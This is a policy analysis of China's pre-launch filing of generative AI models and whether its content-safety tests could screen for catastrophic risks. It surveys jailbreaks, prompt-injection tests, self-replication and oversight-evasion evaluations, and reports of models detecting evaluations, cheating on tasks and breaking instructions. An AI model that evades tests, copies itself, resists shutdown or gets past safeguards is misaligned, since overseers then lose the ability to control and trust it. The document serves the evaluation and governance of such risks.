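# Could China's pre-launch filing of AI models be used to oversee catastrophic AI risks?

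## How pre-launch filing works and what it tests

In China, a company must test a chatbot, image generator or other generative AI service and file it with the state before offering it to the public. Filing (备案, *bei'an*) means submitting the service to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and waiting for it to be accepted. The accompanying testing and paperwork are legally called a "security assessment". Providers had completed filing for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in September and October, according to the CAC's notice for those two months, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

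The CAC runs this system mainly to keep forbidden political and social content out of AI answers. Filing also gives officials access to a model before the public has it, and a way to hold it back. Whether they could use that access to check for much graver dangers, such as help with biological weapons, depends first on what the procedure involves and what its tests measure.

### The rule and its trigger

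Seven government bodies, including the CAC, issued the governing rule in July 2023, and it took effect that August. Article 17, the basis of filing, covers anyone who provides generative AI services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", according to the English translation in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). These providers must carry out a security assessment under existing state provisions and file their algorithms under rules that the CAC had written for recommendation feeds.

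The trigger phrase predates chatbots. It comes from a CAC regulation of November 2018, which Stanford University's DigiChina project translated in *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018). Article 2 of the regulation covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streams and similar services, as well as any other service that gives people a channel for expressing opinions or could incite them to particular activities. Providers had to assess their staffing, their checks on users' real identities, their logs and their means of stopping harmful information from spreading. Rogier Creemers, the translator, observed that the Chinese government's definition of cybersecurity includes the danger that online services destabilise public opinion. The trigger therefore depends on a service's audience and not on whether a model can design a toxin or break into a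 network.

No rule spells out how the phrase applies to a language model. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compared the Chinese system with its British counterpart in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* and found that in practice the duty covers all public-facing AI services, including APIs that users can access. Bit Wise's pseudonymous article *sb 1047 with socialist characteristics*, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024, reported a similarly broad reading, which might extend to some products intended only for businesses.

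Article 17 does not contain the words "before launch." The 2018 regulation requires a report before a new service goes online, but the recommendation rules allow a provider to file up to ten working days after its service starts. Regulators made filing a condition of launch largely through practice. "Practice started first," one lawyer told Bit Wise, "and then formal law-making may follow later." Pi and colleagues also found no explicit legal basis for the rounds of consultation and testing that local offices conduct. Officials could therefore probably change much of what they test, or drop it, without new legislation.

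### From provider to regulator

A provider first tests its own service. It then gives its provincial internet office a self-assessment report, the user agreement, its data-labelling rules, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions, and accounts that officials can use to question the model. The provider may then have to retrain the model several times before the CAC is satisfied, according to Bit Wise. An accepted service receives a filing number, which the provider must display. An app that only calls an already filed model registers with the local office instead, and 955 apps had done so by the end of October 2026.

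Much about the middle stages of this process remains unclear. Some of Bit Wise's sources believed that provincial offices run their own tests, others that they merely forward documents to the CAC, and several lawyers said that the CAC had handed the testing to outside agencies. There are also two parallel filings. The older algorithm filing is largely a formality, while the newer "large-model filing" includes officials' own tests. Only the large-model filing is a serious candidate for overseeing dangerous models. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries in the algorithm register in November 2025, several times the CAC's figure for filed generative AI services. According to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the two filings together require developers to disclose their risk management, technical documentation, arrangements for human oversight, content moderation, and assessments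 of accuracy and cybersecurity.

Scholars have disagreed about whether filing amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reported that many firms now merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, concluded that regulators run something closer to a licensing regime, because they withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. The difference matters a great deal for catastrophic risks, because a register could not stop a dangerous model from launching. The evidence favours Sheehan. Lawyers interviewed by Bit Wise described repeated testing before launch, and Pi and colleagues classify the system as pre-market approval. However, the interviews were few and date from a time when procedures changed from month to month. People outside the government also cannot work out a rejection rate, because the CAC publishes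 only successful filings and a provider whose model falls short adjusts it and tries again.

Ordinary administrative penalties back the filing requirement. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order corrections. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Chambers expects the CAC to take down unfiled public services in enforcement sweeps, especially those with many users or illegal content.

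By August 2024, the CAC had accepted 190 models, and a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was already struggling with the volume and considering a lighter procedure for less risky models. By October 2026, the total was more than six times as large. According to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), providers in Beijing had filed 216 models by February 2026, and officials there credited one-to-one guidance with shortening the wait.

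### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety or security. It appears in both the "security assessment" of Article 17 and the title of the national standard that sets out the tests. The standard's drafters translated the title as "basic security requirements", but translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, preferred "safety". They explain in a note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) that the text is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, and less about deliberate abuse or sabotage.

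Most of the standard concerns what a model may write, so neither "safety" nor "security" describes it well. It contains almost nothing about models that might escape human control, which is what some readers understand by "AI safety", and only a little about network security. A Chinese official who calls for more AI *anquan* may have censorship, hackers or a catastrophe in mind, and readers can tell which only from the risks listed in the document itself. The breadth of the word could also help anyone who wanted to widen the tests, because a regulator already responsible for *anquan* would need no new legal term to take up biological misuse. But that breadth is not evidence that the regulator interprets its task so widely.

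### The 31 risks

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, developed the filing standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The committee operates under the CAC's guidance. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and succeeded TC260-003, a committee document from February 2024. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, but Pi and colleagues describe the standard as the de facto benchmark for large-model filing. Several companies that must meet it helped draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as did universities, state laboratories and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

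It centres on an appendix of 31 risks in five groups. The last column of the appendix's table shows how many test questions a provider should prepare for each risk.

| Group | Risks | What the group covers | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion of state power, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism or extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, other content prohibited by law | 50 |
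| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other discrimination | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, monopoly and unfair competition, other violations | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other rights | 20 |
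| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content and unhelpful content in fields such as medicine, finance and critical infrastructure | 20 |

The five groups follow Article 4 of the Interim Measures almost point for point. That article requires providers to uphold core socialist values, prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and commercial ethics, respect the rights of others, and make content more accurate and reliable. The tests turn this rule about lawful content into categories that an assessor can score. No entry mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. These risks could most plausibly fit under the entries on terrorism and national security, or under the catch-all for other content that the law prohibits.

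### Checks on training data

Testing starts with a model's training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, a provider must sample it. If more than 5 percent of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. After collection, the provider samples the data again and may not train on it if the sample exceeds the same limit. "Illegal and unhealthy" refers mainly to content that contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups.

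The provider must then filter all the remaining data using keywords, automated classifiers or human spot checks. To test the filtering, assessors draw two samples from each type of data (text, images, audio and video). People review one sample of at least 4,000 items, at least 96 percent of which must be free of the listed risks. Software checks the other sample, which must cover at least 10 percent of the data and be at least 98 percent free of those risks.

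Other checks concern where the data came from. Assessors check at least 1,000 items that the provider gathered itself for collection records, and a further 100 for material whose owners had forbidden collection. They review at least a tenth of the open datasets for licence compliance and a tenth of the commercial data deals for valid contracts. They also search two samples of at least 4,000 items for personal and sensitive personal information used without consent. A provider that trains on foreign data must combine it with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, but the standard gives no figure.

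An assessor who carries out these checks sees sourcing records, contracts and training logs, which a conversation with the finished chatbot could not provide. The standard also requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors (hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) and to audit the software they use to build the models.

### Question banks and pass rates

To test the model itself, a provider prepares three banks of questions. The largest has at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out risky answers, and covers all 31 risks and every language and type of content that the service supports. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. It covers only the 17 risks in the groups on socialist values and discrimination, with at least 20 questions on each risk.

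The third bank also contains at least 500 questions, but these are ones the model should answer. Without them, a provider could pass by making its model refuse anything sensitive. The questions cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A model therefore has to discuss China's political system without producing anything on the forbidden list.

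Providers should refresh the question banks at least once a month. They also keep a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, which they should update every week. Assessors draw random questions from the banks and score the model's answers.

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Risky questions, answers judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
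| Risky questions, answers judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

All of these are content safety tests, which check whether a model's answers contain forbidden material and whether it refuses forbidden questions and answers permitted ones. The pass rates are averages over a whole sample, with no separate threshold for any single risk. In a question bank of the minimum size, a risk with 20 questions makes up 1 percent of the bank, so a model could give forbidden answers to all 20 and still score 99 percent if it did well on the rest. Even in the stricter refusal test, a risk with 20 of the 500 questions would supply about 12 of the 300 in a typical sample. Failing all 12 would add up to 4 percent, which is within the permitted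 5. This may be tolerable for a regulator who wants a generally well-behaved chatbot and has other controls after launch, but it would be a poor way to screen for a danger where one complete answer could be enough to cause harm.

The numbers differ in standing. The 90 percent rule and the 5 percent limits on data sources are in the main text of the standard, while the bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". CSET also doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter provisions, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

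### What changed from the 2024 document

CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation of TC260-003, contains the same 31 risks, minimum bank sizes, and pass and refusal rates as the 2025 standard. The list of risks was a binding ("normative") appendix in the 2024 document, but the 2025 standard offers it only for reference. In 2024 a model's answers had to pass three separate checks, by people, by keywords and by classifiers, and the 2025 standard merges the two automated checks. The 2025 standard is stricter about data, because the samples of 4,000 items and of 10 percent now apply to each type of data rather than to the whole collection.

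The committee also dropped several provisions of the 2024 document from the 2025 text. One required a provider that built on another company's foundation model (a large general model that others adapt) to choose one that had gone through filing. Another required an assessment of the supply chain for chips and software, and a third was a sentence on long-term risks. Under the 2024 document, providers had to act against a user after three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day, but the 2025 text lets each provider set its own limit. The additions include the inspection for backdoors and a section on models that run on a user's own device, which requires the provider to install a module that reviews content and keeps logs.

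The revision shows that TC260 can rewrite the tests within about two years, and add or remove technical duties, without any change to Article 17. This time the committee refined the content tests.

### Catastrophic risk, misuse and loss of control

A reformed filing system would have to catch a different kind of danger. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass harm from an AI system, such as an AI-run attack on electricity networks that leaves a large region without power for weeks. The models of most concern are frontier models, the general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time.

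Catastrophic harm could come from misuse, when a person deliberately uses a model to cause it. For example, a chatbot might guide someone with no laboratory training through each step of growing and spreading a dangerous virus, and help them after each failed attempt. Harm could also come from loss of control, when an AI system acts against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. For example, an AI agent due for shutdown might copy itself to servers that its developer cannot reach and keep running. China's 2018 internet regulation uses a similar phrase about crowds, requiring providers to guard against "losing control over social mobilization".

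Developers and government institutes look for these dangers with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what harmful tasks a model can perform or help with when skilled testers try hard to get it to do so. For example, a tester might see how far a model can break into a practice network. A content safety test instead scores what the model writes.

### The argument for reuse

The case for using filing to oversee catastrophic risks is that adding tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks to an existing process looks quicker than creating a new licensing authority. Officials can already test a model with questions before launch and withhold acceptance until the provider changes it. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. Providers also already maintain test banks and must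 have a procedure for reassessing a model after an important update.

Bit Wise wrote in 2024 that a true licensing system could become "a more formidable instrument for governing future frontier AI risks". By August 2026 the idea had reached the trade press, in the Compliance Week headline *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026). Mythos is a model that the American developer Anthropic offers to organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research that apply for it. The headline implies that China's existing release gate would work against such a model, which is true only if five conditions are all met.

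1. The tests can measure catastrophic risks. Either questions with scored answers must be able to reveal whether a model could help to make a weapon or escape control, or the procedure must have room for tests that can.

2. Official policy asks for it. A provincial office is unlikely to hold up a major company's product over a danger that no law, plan or standard tells it to look for.

3. The rule reaches the right models. Article 17 attaches to services for the public in mainland China, and the Measures exempt research and development that stays away from that public. A frontier model could do harm inside the company that trained it, or as an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone can run and alter it.

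4. Someone competent can do the testing. Judging whether an answer insults a national hero takes different staff from judging whether a laboratory protocol would work, and the second kind of tester also needs computing power, secure facilities and deep access to the model.

5. The authorities want to use filing this way. They would have to delay or refuse a commercially valuable model because of a harm that has not yet happened, while Chinese companies compete with American ones and the same government urges them to move faster.

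## Why content tests do not measure dangerous capabilities or loss of control

The filing standard tests a model's answers to questions. Catastrophic risk depends more on what a skilled person can get the model to do, and on how the model behaves when it works on its own with access to tools. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others, so a model could pass every test in the standard and still be dangerous.

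### Answers, abilities and conduct

Tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, show how far the results can diverge. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model within weeks of its release. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when testers added the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

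CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 as an agent, using software tools over many steps, on ten tasks from a benchmark called ExploitBench. In each task, the model receives a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and must build the most powerful attack it can from the flaw. GLM-5.2 did not refuse once. On the full benchmark of 41 flaws, it earned 21 percent of the available marks, compared with 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

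The two results are consistent because the 30 requests each stated a harmful purpose, while the ExploitBench tasks were neutrally worded requests for the same sort of work. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyberattacks when the request is not overtly malicious. Someone who saw only the refusals would have judged the model fairly safe and learned nothing about how good it was at building attacks.

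How a model behaves as an agent is another separate matter. CAISI hid instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents that GLM-5.2 was handling, to test whether an outsider could hijack it. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none worked. Overall, GLM-5.2 did well at refusing malicious questions and resisting hijacking, was moderately good at building attacks, and did not refuse to build them.

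### What the standard's tests record

The standard requires the first of these measurements, the model's answers. Its 90 percent pass mark applies to "model-generated content", which CSET's translation defines as output that comes directly from the model, without further processing. Assessors are thus supposed to score the model without the provider's keyword filter. This reflects the model's underlying abilities somewhat better than testing the finished app would, but any refusals the developer trained into the model remain.

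The rule on refusals is also narrow. A model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal and unhealthy content, and it must answer everything else. But in biology and computer security, dangerous requests often look like ordinary professional work. On CAISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 refused the obvious cases and carried out the rest. This is roughly what the rule would produce, although nobody has shown that Z.ai trained the model with the rule in mind.

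The standard contains technical duties that sound closer to a test of a model's abilities or conduct. Providers must monitor for adversarial attacks and inspect their models for backdoors. But assessors check both duties by reading documents to confirm that the provider has a detection scheme and keeps records of using it. The assessment method does not include having assessors attack the model themselves.

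### How evaluators test for biological misuse

Evaluations of biological misuse usually start with questions that have known answers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists two widely used sets: LAB-Bench, which covers skills for biological research, and WMDP, which covers knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Software can score thousands of multiple-choice answers quickly. A low score is reassuring if the testers tried hard to get a high one, but a high score is harder to interpret because someone can know a great deal of virology and still fail at laboratory work.

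Evaluators therefore compare the model with specialists on tasks closer to laboratory work. They might give it a protocol containing a mistake, ask why the experiment failed, and score its answer against those of working biologists. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, protocol writing and laboratory troubleshooting. Specialists also question the model directly, a practice called expert red-teaming, in which they follow up its answers as a determined user would and judge whether what they extract would work.

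The most direct evidence comes from trials with people. Researchers split volunteers with little training into two groups, give one group access to the model and the other only ordinary resources, and measure the difference in performance, called the model's "uplift". In one trial that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites, participants with a model were about four times as accurate as those without. Such trials require recruitment, supervision and time, and a result on a written task does not establish what the same people could do in a laboratory.

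In this work, evaluators try to test models with their safeguards off. For its capability tests of American models, CAISI used versions without the outer layer of filters, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. It left in place the refusals trained into the models, so it did not measure the worst case. Anyone can remove those trained refusals from an open-weight model, for example through "abliteration", which alters the model's parameters.

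The last step is to decide how much ability is too much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to do this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Part of the method compares the reliability of a model's help with thresholds drawn from past cases, such as a set of 23 known thefts of nuclear material. The four thresholds ranged from 4 to 55 percent. The model tested exceeded only the radiological threshold, set at 7 percent, and the framework recommended finding out why, fixing the problem and testing again. Good results on the other three types of weapon could not make up for this one, whereas they could under the filing standard's averaged pass marks.

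Filing requires hardly any of this. A provider prepares questions and rules for recognising forbidden answers, but it does not need a key of scientifically correct answers, specialists to judge whether a protocol would work, volunteers, or a version of the model that does not refuse. A refusal also counts as a pass in a content safety test, whereas in a capability test it is a missing result, and a tester who sees many refusals has to find a way round them before drawing any conclusion.

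### How evaluators test for loss of control

Loss of control requires a model that can escape or resist its operators and that would do so. Evaluators test for the ability and the tendency separately.

To measure a model's ability to escape, evaluators break an escape into steps they can score. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests whether an agent can find its own files, retrieve its weights (the numbers that make up the model), copy them to another machine and run the copy there. UK AISI uses a similar benchmark, RepliBench. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were good at the early steps of obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

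Other evaluators, such as the American group METR, measure how long a task a model can complete without help. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete, half the time, tasks that take a human about 2 hours 40 minutes. It judged this to be well below what a model would need to replicate itself and evade its operators. The newsletter writer miclchen, in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, calls this reasoning an "inability argument" and warns that it gets harder to sustain as models improve. It also fails if the testers did not bring out everything the model could do.

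UK AISI notes that a perfect score on RepliBench would not show that a model would try to copy itself unprompted. Evaluators therefore also test how a model chooses to behave. They put an agent in a simulated workplace and give it a goal that misbehaviour would help it achieve. They might tell it halfway through a job that the operator is about to switch it off, and record whether it stops, argues or disables the switch. To test for deception, they compare the agent's account of its actions with the log. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* grades the evasion of monitoring in five stages, from noticing oversight to dismantling it.

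These tests have their own weakness, since a model may notice them. Fattahi's (2026) summary of the intergovernmental *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among its main findings that models are learning to tell safety evaluations from real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass and still be unsafe. TC260's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 also mentions models that deceive their evaluators. Evaluators respond by making the simulations more realistic and reading the model's intermediate reasoning where they can.

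An official who only has a chatbot login cannot do most of this. The work requires simulated computer networks, tools for the agent to use, complete logs and many long runs, because an agent's behavior can change with small details of the setting. Officials could easily add "Would you resist being shut down?" to a question bank, but a model trained on such questions will learn to say no, so its answer is evidence of little more than how the model responds to questions about shutdown.

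### What a thousand questions can miss

Even for dangers that do show up in answers, the standard's samples are too small and its pass marks too low. With a 90 percent pass mark on 1,000 questions, a model can give 100 forbidden answers and still pass. The refusal test is stricter, with 300 questions and a 95 percent pass mark, but a model can still pass with 15 forbidden answers.

Suppose the CAC kept the sample of 1,000 but demanded a perfect score, and a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 attempts on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting 1,000 safe answers in a row is 0.999^1,000, so the test would miss the problem about 37 percent of the time.

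The same formula gives the number of attempts a tester would need. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995 attempts, all of them clean, because a model at that rate would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. A shortcut that statisticians call the "rule of three" divides three by the rate to be ruled out, which gives about 3,000.

| True rate of dangerous answers | Chance that 300 attempts show none | Chance that 1,000 attempts show none | Clean attempts needed for 95% confidence that the rate is lower |
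|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | Less than 0.01% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 37% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 90% | About 30,000 |

All of these attempts would have to test for the danger in question, but most of the questions used in filing would cover other risks. Suppose the CAC added biological misuse as a 32nd risk, with 50 questions, the minimum for each risk in the most serious groups. Those questions would make up 2.5 percent of a bank of 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that answered one in 100 of them dangerously would answer all 25 safely about 78 percent of the time. If it gave one dangerous answer, its overall score would fall by a tenth of a percentage point.

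Even if a model gives a dangerous answer only once in 1,000 tries, a person who wants instructions for a weapon can write a script that asks 3,000 times and have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer.

Larger samples would help with this problem but not solve it, because the calculation assumes that the tester's questions resemble the attacker's. Attackers look for phrasing that works and then reuse it. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, 2026) found that models from several companies, including Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, did well on standard benchmarks, but their worst-case safety rates fell below 6 percent when testers attacked them. Three thousand clean answers to plain questions would not have revealed this weakness, though someone good at jailbreaks might have found it in a few days.

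### What evaluators have found in Chinese models

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, has run the broadest independent monitoring of these risks in China. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 leading Chinese and foreign developers in four domains: cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia scored each model for capability and safety and calculated a Risk Index for each domain. Concordia's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that over one year the highest index of any model rose by 31 percent for cyberattack, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control.

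Among the Chinese models, the indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then declined in cyberattack, biology and chemistry, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in every domain. DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax all helped to draft the filing standard, so they knew its content tests well. The safety training that those tests encourage might have contributed to the declines in their indices, but Concordia's figures are not enough to separate its effect from other causes.

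The biology results are the most relevant to filing, because part of Concordia's method resembles the standard's refusal test. On SOSBench-Bio, a set of harmful biological requests, only 15 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of them, and 35 percent refused less than 20 percent. Four models outperformed human experts at finding faults in biological protocols. Concordia also found that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were far more capable than other models but only about as safe.

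Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse had improved by the first quarter of 2026 while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This would be expected if developers got better at training models to refuse requests but refusal did little to improve how agents behave. Concordia launched a second version of its platform in July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase may come from changes in the platform, so comparing the new figures with those from 2025 is risky.

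SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026) reported that the model was only a few months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyber and biological tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the "dual-use" biological tasks, which could serve legitimate research as well as harm. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

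SaferAI's result looks at odds with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests. The wording of the tasks probably explains the difference, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit tasks set by either CAISI or SaferAI. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model complied and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

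Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was more capable, and the company delayed releasing its weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 independently. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that the model succeeded at multistage attacks and, in separate tests, broke its instructions. Breaking instructions to finish a task is a small instance of the conduct that loss-of-control tests are designed to detect, and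 a question bank cannot detect it.

Tests of agents show the gap most clearly. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) is a benchmark that tests agents in scenarios lasting several turns. DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax M2.7, GLM 5.1 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite failed every scenario about loss of control. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did too, so the weakness is not specific to Chinese models. Results varied much more on the scenarios about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the lowest failure rate, at 30 percent, compared with 40 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

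ForesightSafety Bench, a Chinese benchmark from the Beijing AI Safety Institute, covers 22 leading models and 94 kinds of risk. Nearly all the models also did well on basic content safety and much less well on autonomous action and dangerous scientific knowledge, according to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026). Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (December 2026) reported large differences in how models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. In 2025, Concordia had found open-weight and proprietary models about equally safe, except in biology. Both the models and what was tested had changed between the two reports.

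These results are limited evidence about filing, because filing covers services that companies offer to the Chinese public, whereas CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's service might produce different results. The Chinese app may have filters that were absent from CAISI's tests, but people who download the model will not encounter them.

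### What carries over from content testing

A defender of filing could accept all of this and reply that much of the filing process would still be useful. That argument is strongest for refusal tests. A set of harmful biological requests has the same form as the bank of questions that a model must refuse, and a provider could add one within a month. On Concordia's 2025 figures, at most 15 percent of models could have met the standard's 95 percent mark on SOSBench-Bio, so a regulator who applied that mark to biology would have made most developers do more training. Better refusals would also stop some of the many people who might misuse a model but have little skill and will use whatever app is on their phone.

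The bank of questions that a model must answer is useful here too, because it can show whether a model refuses too much. Biologists and network defenders ask questions that resemble an attacker's, and refusing all of them also does harm. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because American models declined to help. A regulator who tested only for refusals would push Chinese developers towards models that also refuse legitimate requests.

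Question banks could also include knowledge tests, which check for correct answers rather than forbidden ones. Such tests could clear weak models with little effort, leaving scarce experts free to examine the strong ones. They no longer distinguish well among the strongest models, because these already match or beat specialists on many written tasks. The questions would also need protection. Providers and local offices can exchange politically sensitive questions with little harm, but good questions about making pathogens more dangerous are themselves hazardous, and a provider that has the questions can train its model on them.

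Testing jailbreak resistance would be a fairly natural extension of the current tests. The standard describes its test questions as ones that can make the model produce risky output, which leaves room for jailbreak prompts, and it already requires providers to watch for adversarial attacks. Concordia used a benchmark of 31 jailbreak methods, on which only 40 percent of models scored above 80 out of 100. Assessors could run a similar benchmark through the accounts they already receive. The main change would be that assessors attack a provider's defences instead of reading its records of them, and they would have to keep up with new jailbreak methods.

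Data filtering may be the most valuable part, because it limits what a model learns, not just what it will output. A model stripped of its refusals would still lack the filtered information, so the protection could survive the publication of its weights, at least until someone retrained the model on the missing material. But the standard's current limits suit offensive text, which does harm in proportion to its quantity. The automated check allows 2 percent of the sampled data to fail. At that rate, a collection of a billion documents would contain 20 million that fail, and a few hundred detailed papers might be enough to teach a dangerous method. Specialists would need to define what biology filters remove, and the filters would also remove some legitimate knowledge.

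Very little of the present filing procedure carries over to testing for loss of control. The standard requires providers to reassess a model after an important update and to have emergency measures ready, and a regulator could add agent tests to both requirements. But the procedure includes nothing like these tests, which involve simulated networks, long runs and complete logs.

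## What Chinese official documents say about catastrophic risk

The CAC could probably add tests for weapons misuse or loss of control to filing without a new law, but its officials would need some sign that the state wants them to. Chinese authorities have written about both dangers in growing detail since at least February 2024, though almost entirely in non-binding documents. The filing standard still contains no test for either danger.

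Chinese official documents differ in legal force. A statute from the national legislature outranks rules from ministries and agencies, such as the Interim Measures. Recommended national standards, such as the filing standard, are formally voluntary. TC260 also publishes frameworks and guidelines, which impose no duties of their own. A leader's speech is not law either, but it can change what officials focus on.

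The standard still matters most for filing because officials judge models by it. Adding one test to it would change filing more than adding a broad clause to a statute.

### The 2024 sentence on long-term risks

TC260-003, the committee document that set out the filing tests in February 2024, contained one sentence on catastrophic risk. In CSET's translation, it said providers "shall pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI. It told them to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The sentence covered both misuse and loss of control. It was worded as a requirement, since the document uses "shall" for duties and "should" for recommendations.

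But the document included no test for it. The sentence was in Chapter 4, on general provisions, and the document told providers to assess themselves against Chapters 5 to 8, which cover training data, the model, safety measures and the question banks. Providers marked each provision in those chapters as conforming, not conforming or not applicable. If they marked none as not conforming, they concluded that they had fully met the requirements. A company could therefore ignore the sentence on long-term risks and still truthfully tell the CAC, in a report signed by its legal representative, that it had met all the requirements.

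The sentence does not appear in the general provisions of TC260's earlier draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). That draft required providers to assess themselves against every provision and submit evidence for each. If TC260 had kept this rule when it added the sentence, every provider would have had to write something about deception and self-replication. Instead, TC260 narrowed the assessment to four chapters in the same revision. It may have done so simply for practical reasons, since an assessor can hardly mark a general statement as met or unmet.

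| Text | Sentence on long-term risks | What the assessment covers |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, October 2023 | Absent | Every provision |
| TC260-003, February 2024 | Present, in Chapter 4 | Chapters 5 to 8 |
| Draft national standard, May 2024 | Absent | Key points on training data, answers and refusals |
| Filing standard, issued April 2025 | Absent | Training data, the model and safety measures |

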